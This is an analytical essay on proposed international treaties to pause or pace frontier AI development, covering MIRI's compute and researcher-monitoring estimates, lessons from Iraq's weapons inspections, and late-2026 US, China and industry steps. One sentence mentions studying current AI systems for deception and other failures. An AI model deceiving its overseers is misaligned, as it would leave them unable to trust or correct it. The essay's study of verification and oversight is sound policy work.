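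MIRI expects some cheating to escape notice. One of its researchers guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 advanced chips (counted as equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip) would go unmonitored. Such a chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 30 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about four days, but would need more than a year for a run of 10²⁶. With 500,000 chips, the larger run would take about eight days. The treaty would therefore hold a secret project with 10,000 chips well behind today's largest efforts, but would hardly slow the computing of one with 500,000.

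The institute's argument that secret research would be slow depends on keeping the most important researchers out of it. The same researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped, progress in methods would fall to about a third of its present rate, and thinks that watching 500 known people is manageable. MIRI concedes that it has no precise definition of the research it would ban, and that its plan would work less well if AI systems could do the research themselves. Its researchers are also undecided about running a supervised "shadow" project to learn what a secret one could achieve. This would reduce the uncertainty but might create the danger that the treaty is meant to prevent.

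Some critics worry about groups outside any treaty. A drug cartel, for instance, has money and might buy unused chips and hire researchers who lost their jobs because of a ban. MIRI replies that few chips would go unused, because owners could still run existing systems on monitored ones, and that governments would treat chip smuggling much like the smuggling of nuclear material. This seems a fair answer for cartels, which would have to acquire both the equipment and the expertise, but it is less convincing for a large state that already has them.

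In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

MIRI's argument also depends on who fears superintelligence. A government that thought superintelligence would kill its own people would have no reason to cheat. The leaders most likely to cheat are those who think the danger is exaggerated or that their own scientists can control it. They would have to take the threat of punishment seriously without sharing the belief behind it. A threat to destroy data centres might not be credible against a country with nuclear weapons. Even in 1990, Britain and the United States put other interests first when they had good evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme.

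### Iraq had disarmed and few believed it

Suspicion can also fall on a government that has mostly complied. After the 1991 Gulf War the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons under inspection. Iraq cheated at first, denying until 1995 that it had ever run an offensive germ weapons programme and passing off its main anthrax plant, Al Hakam, as an animal feed factory.

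By 2003 Iraq had largely disarmed. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also thought Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Iraq had destroyed much of the material without inspectors present. In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, told the Security Council that Iraq claimed to have destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991, but that he had seen no convincing evidence of it. The United States and its allies invaded in March.

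The inspections that winter found no hidden stockpile, but a government already sure of Iraq's guilt had little reason to change its mind. Suppose it was 95 per cent certain that Iraq had hidden weapons, and thought the inspectors had an even chance of finding them. Their finding nothing would have lowered its estimate only to about 90 per cent.

Iraq's position differed from that of a party to a deferral agreement, since the Security Council had imposed the terms on a defeated country, but the practical lesson still applies. A company or government that quietly deletes a forbidden AI system may be unable to show later that it did so. It would do better to invite the other parties to watch the deletion.

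### Where governments and companies stood in December 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. According to IFP, an American think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" AI systems' work on AI research through international coordination. Building the means to slow down later is easier to accept than an immediate halt.

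Amodei went further in September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of its own employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

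He argued that an extra year or two would be valuable because researchers can study current systems, unlike those of 2023, for deception and other failures. He did not want the United States to give up its lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed limits on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

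Chip limits hedge against Chinese cheating, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to doubt the offer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep an American monopoly.

By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing a law that would include them, along with testing rules and speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Evaluators could make an American company's promises much easier to check inside the United States. They would do little to reassure the Chinese government unless it trusted them or could send its own.

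Trump's government chose a voluntary accord with AI companies. On 29 September he announced that their executives had signed it and that it would include internal and external reviews, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that chooses its own auditor has some of the influence over it that the Soviet fisheries ministry had over its inspectors, though an outside firm has other clients and a reputation to protect.

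Trump's statements on working with China on AI have shifted. On 24 September, before President Xi Jinping's visit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Five days later he said that governing AI together with Xi would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. On 20 November, back from a summit in Shenzhen, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for him and notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control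 of military SI*.

The US and China have a standing dialogue. During Xi's visit they agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as an obstacle to the alert system. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks in Shenzhen aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents. These aims don't include verification. An incident channel relies on self-reporting, so it can carry honest warnings but can't reveal a breach that a government hides.

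The most specific result so far concerns armed forces. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. As it stands, either government could break it without the other finding out, and the two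 might disagree about what counted as a breach.

IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* points to the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment as a model. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their methods. The Soviet Union was secretly breaking the Biological Weapons Convention at the time, so two governments can evidently develop checks together while one of them is cheating on something else.
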